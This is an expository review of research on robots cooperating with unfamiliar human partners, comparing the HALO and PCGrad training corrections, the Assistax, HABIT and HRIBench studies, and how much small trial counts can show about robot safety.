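Suppose each policy has only one adjustable number, and the separate updates would raise the robot's number by 0.3 and the proxy's by 1. Raising the robot's number by a small amount increases the gap by the same amount, while the proxy's number doesn't affect it. If the gap has to shrink by 0.1, HALO lowers the robot's number by 0.1 instead of raising it by 0.3, and still raises the proxy's by 1.

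When agents share a single return, exact calculations would leave no gap between their individual updates and the team's update. In the earlier example of two robots learning which way to tilt a table, each robot's update is the rate at which the return changes with its probability of tilting left, and the two rates together make up the team's update. The gap must therefore come from the approximations that agents use to estimate these rates. HALO may make joint training more stable, but its correction does not itself prepare a robot for an unfamiliar partner.

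In nine simulated scenarios, jointly trained teams succeeded 86.0% of the time with HALO and 82.1% with PCGrad, a simpler correction that removes the conflicting part of opposing updates. Teams trained with a standard method that has neither correction succeeded 77.1% of the time. The gap changed much more, falling from 4.89 with the standard method to 0.20 with PCGrad and 0.09 with HALO, so a large reduction in the gap evidently brings only a modest improvement in task success.

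The researchers then tested three robots with a person. Two had trained with a learning proxy, one using PCGrad and the other HALO. The third had trained with a pair of boxes that stood in for the person and followed a script with some random variation. Each robot had five trials per task.

| Result | Trained with a script | PCGrad | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to push the object to its destination | 74.2 s | 65.2 s | 61.7 s |
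| Drops in the narrow passage | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Average time through the narrow passage | 101.6 s | 81.5 s | 76.2 s |
| Drops with the long board | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Drift after the person stopped with the board | No result | 1.59 cm/s | 1.22 cm/s |

PCGrad and HALO had the same drop rates, so these figures are stronger evidence for training with a partner that learns than for HALO's correction. The HALO robot was a little faster and steadier than the PCGrad robot, but averages over five trials are too uncertain to show that the correction caused the difference. The drift also matters in practice, because a HALO robot that kept drifting at 1.22 cm per second would pull the board about 24 cm during a 20-second stop.

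The results don't show that every script would do badly. The random variation in this one represented uneven walking, small changes in height and slight turns, but not sudden stops like those the person made in the long-board trials. The handover study suggests that adding random stops to the script might have removed much of this weakness, but Zhang and colleagues did not report testing this. The script-trained robot also received only its partner's position, velocity and direction, while the other robots received her height, torso angle and wrist positions as well.

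A robot trained jointly with a proxy may have learned to coordinate only with that proxy. The physical trials provide some evidence against this, since the HALO robot carried objects with a person who had taken no part in the simulated training, and waited when she stopped. But a planner had already chosen the object's path, and both simulated agents could see the next five metres of it. Where to go was therefore largely settled, and the partners mainly had to coordinate speed, height and timing.

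The person may also have done some of the adapting. The researchers don't report how many people took part or how much they had practised with the robot. The paper is inconsistent about whether the robot and the proxy learned separately. Its introduction says that a robot and a person can't share one set of network parameters, but an appendix describes training with shared parameters. If one network controlled both agents, the training was close to self-play.

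Tests with proxies from other training runs would help settle this, but they could miss a convention that all the runs share, as in the handover study. Tests with several people who have never used the robot would be more informative.

### What counts as a new partner

HOTSPOT, a 2024 platform, treated mixed teams of people and robots as an ad hoc teamwork problem. Later studies differ in what is unfamiliar to the robot about its test partner. It can be what the person wants, how she looks or how she does the task.

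*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on what people want. In its simulations, a robot arm helps a person by scratching an itch, brushing her teeth, feeding her, or washing or lifting her arm. The person can move her head or arm to help. For each task, the researchers created 630 versions of this person with different disabilities and preferences. Some want the robot to move more slowly or press more gently, and some strongly dislike repeated poking.

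If someone prefers a force between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons, the robot earns the full reward for force within that range. The reward drops to about 61% just outside it and to 4% at 5 newtons.

Hinckeldey and colleagues trained the robot with 5 partners and tested it with the other 625. To make the test hard, they chose the 5 who cared most about speed for training. The robot scored clearly lower with the new partners, almost entirely because it failed to satisfy their preferences. They report that this gap shrank significantly when they trained the robot with more partners or chose the training and test partners at random. They give no figures for the improvement, so it is unclear how many partners would be enough.

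The robot received each partner's preferred ranges, and how much they mattered, as a list of seven numbers, so it did not have to work out what its partners wanted. With only five such lists, it had little chance to learn how to adjust its movements to them. A patient at home would be more likely to flinch or ask for a gentler touch than to supply numbers, so a real robot would also have to interpret her reaction. The simulation has no soft skin, and excessive force only reduces the reward, whereas it could injure a real patient.

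The HABIT dataset contains 10,563 recordings, or 164 hours, made with ten people. Song and colleagues used it to train two existing robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each model learned six test tasks from about 200 recordings per task. The researchers then ran 20 trials for each condition, with people whose appearance was new to the models.

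π0.5 succeeded in 91 of 120 trials with a person who had appeared in the training data. It succeeded in 77 with two new people per task, and in 78 when the familiar person wore clothes of a new colour. Because these two results were so close, much of the drop with new people may have come from the change in appearance. Most of the additional failures were in handling objects, though the robots also misread more pointing gestures from people with unfamiliar builds.

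The new people did the tasks in a familiar way. Early in the project, the researchers found that people given a general instruction, such as cleaning a shelf together, divided and ordered the work very differently. These differences made the recordings inconsistent, so the researchers wrote a workflow for each task and told both the person and the robot's operator to follow it. In some tests, they also fixed the order in which the person picked up objects.

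A person who follows the workflow has already agreed to part of a joint policy. The HABIT robots can adjust to the person's position and timing within that workflow, but the tests don't show whether they could find out which plan a stranger prefers.

Training on some tasks helped the robots with others. When π0.5 first trained on HABIT tasks outside the test set, it needed only 50 recordings of a waste-sorting task to do as well as it otherwise did with 200. On the shelf-cleaning task, it reached 60% success with 100 recordings, but never exceeded 45% without the earlier training.

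### People who get in the way

Song and colleagues also trained the two models on recordings of robots working alone. The recordings that included people helped most when the person and the robot did separate jobs at the same table. In these tasks, π0.5 pulled back all 92 times the person's arm entered its workspace. GR00T N1.6 did so 89% of the time in one task and 95% in the other.

In a further test with two people, π0.5 avoided a collision in 44 of 46 encounters. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which never occurred in training because each recording included only one person besides the robot's operator.

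A robot can also depend too heavily on having someone there. In the bread task, a robot trained only on recordings with people waited for a pointing gesture even when it was alone. Training on recordings both with and without people solved this problem and gave the highest success rates whether or not a person was present.

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes less cooperative human behaviour. In its 13 simulated tasks, a virtual person instructs the robot, works with it or interferes. The researchers adapted three robot models to these tasks and tested them with human movements the models had not seen. The best success rate was 53% with instructors and 50% with collaborators. With people who interfered, all three models succeeded only 10% of the time. The models followed the required order of steps in these tasks, but often continued with the original plan after the person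 had disrupted it.

The usual definition of ad hoc teamwork assumes a common goal, so it excludes people who deliberately interfere. But a cooperative person may also interfere unintentionally, such as by reaching across the robot's path to get her coffee or misplacing an object.

A small physical study used a different robot arm, with three tasks and ten trials of each. After training on 20 real demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. When it trained on simulated interactions from HRIBench before the real demonstrations, it succeeded in 13, still fewer than half. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation, because simulated people can't reproduce the full variety of human behaviour and the simulation only approximates physical contact.

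### What small samples can establish

The studies protect against different kinds of harm and test different kinds of unfamiliarity.

| Study | Partners in the tests | Repetition | What was new about the partner | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoshnazar and colleagues | Simulated hands | 200 handovers in most tests, two training runs | Start time, speed and way of letting go | Strong contact counted as failure |
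| Zhang and colleagues (HALO) | At least one person, number not reported | 5 trials per task and robot | A real person instead of a simulated proxy | None reported |
| Hinckeldey and colleagues | 625 simulated people per task | 16 training runs | Preferences and disabilities | Simulation only |
| Song and colleagues | Three people, two of them new in each task | 20 trials per condition | Clothing and build | Collisions counted as failure; emergency stop and safety briefings during data collection |
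| Liu and colleagues | Simulated people, and at least one real person in the physical trials | 10 simulated or 10 physical trials per task | Timing and movement | Collisions and unsafe contact scored in simulation |

The robust-planning study by You and colleagues had ten human participants, more than the HABIT tests, but they played a computer game and had no physical contact with a robot.

Even five trials can reveal a large difference. In the HALO study, seven of the 15 long-board trials ended in a drop, including all five with the script-trained robot. If the three robots had been equally likely to drop the board, the chance that those seven drops would include all five of that robot's trials is about 0.7%. This calculation treats the trials as independent, which is questionable if the same person carried the board each time and improved with practice.

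Five trials can't show that a robot is safe, however. A robot that drops its load on 45% of trips still has about a 5% chance of completing five trips without a drop. The 92 HABIT encounters without a collision are much better evidence but are still compatible with a collision rate of about 3% per encounter. In the more crowded of the two tasks, the robot had to give way about three times per job. At 20 jobs a day, a 3% rate would mean nearly two collisions a day.

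Repeating a test with the same person also reveals little about how people differ. Suppose one customer in five does something the robot can't handle, such as stopping often to rest. A test with one randomly chosen customer has an 80% chance of missing this problem, however many trials she completes. With three customers, the chance is still 51%. It takes 14 to have at least a 95% chance of including one who exposes the problem, and none of these physical studies is known to have included that many people.
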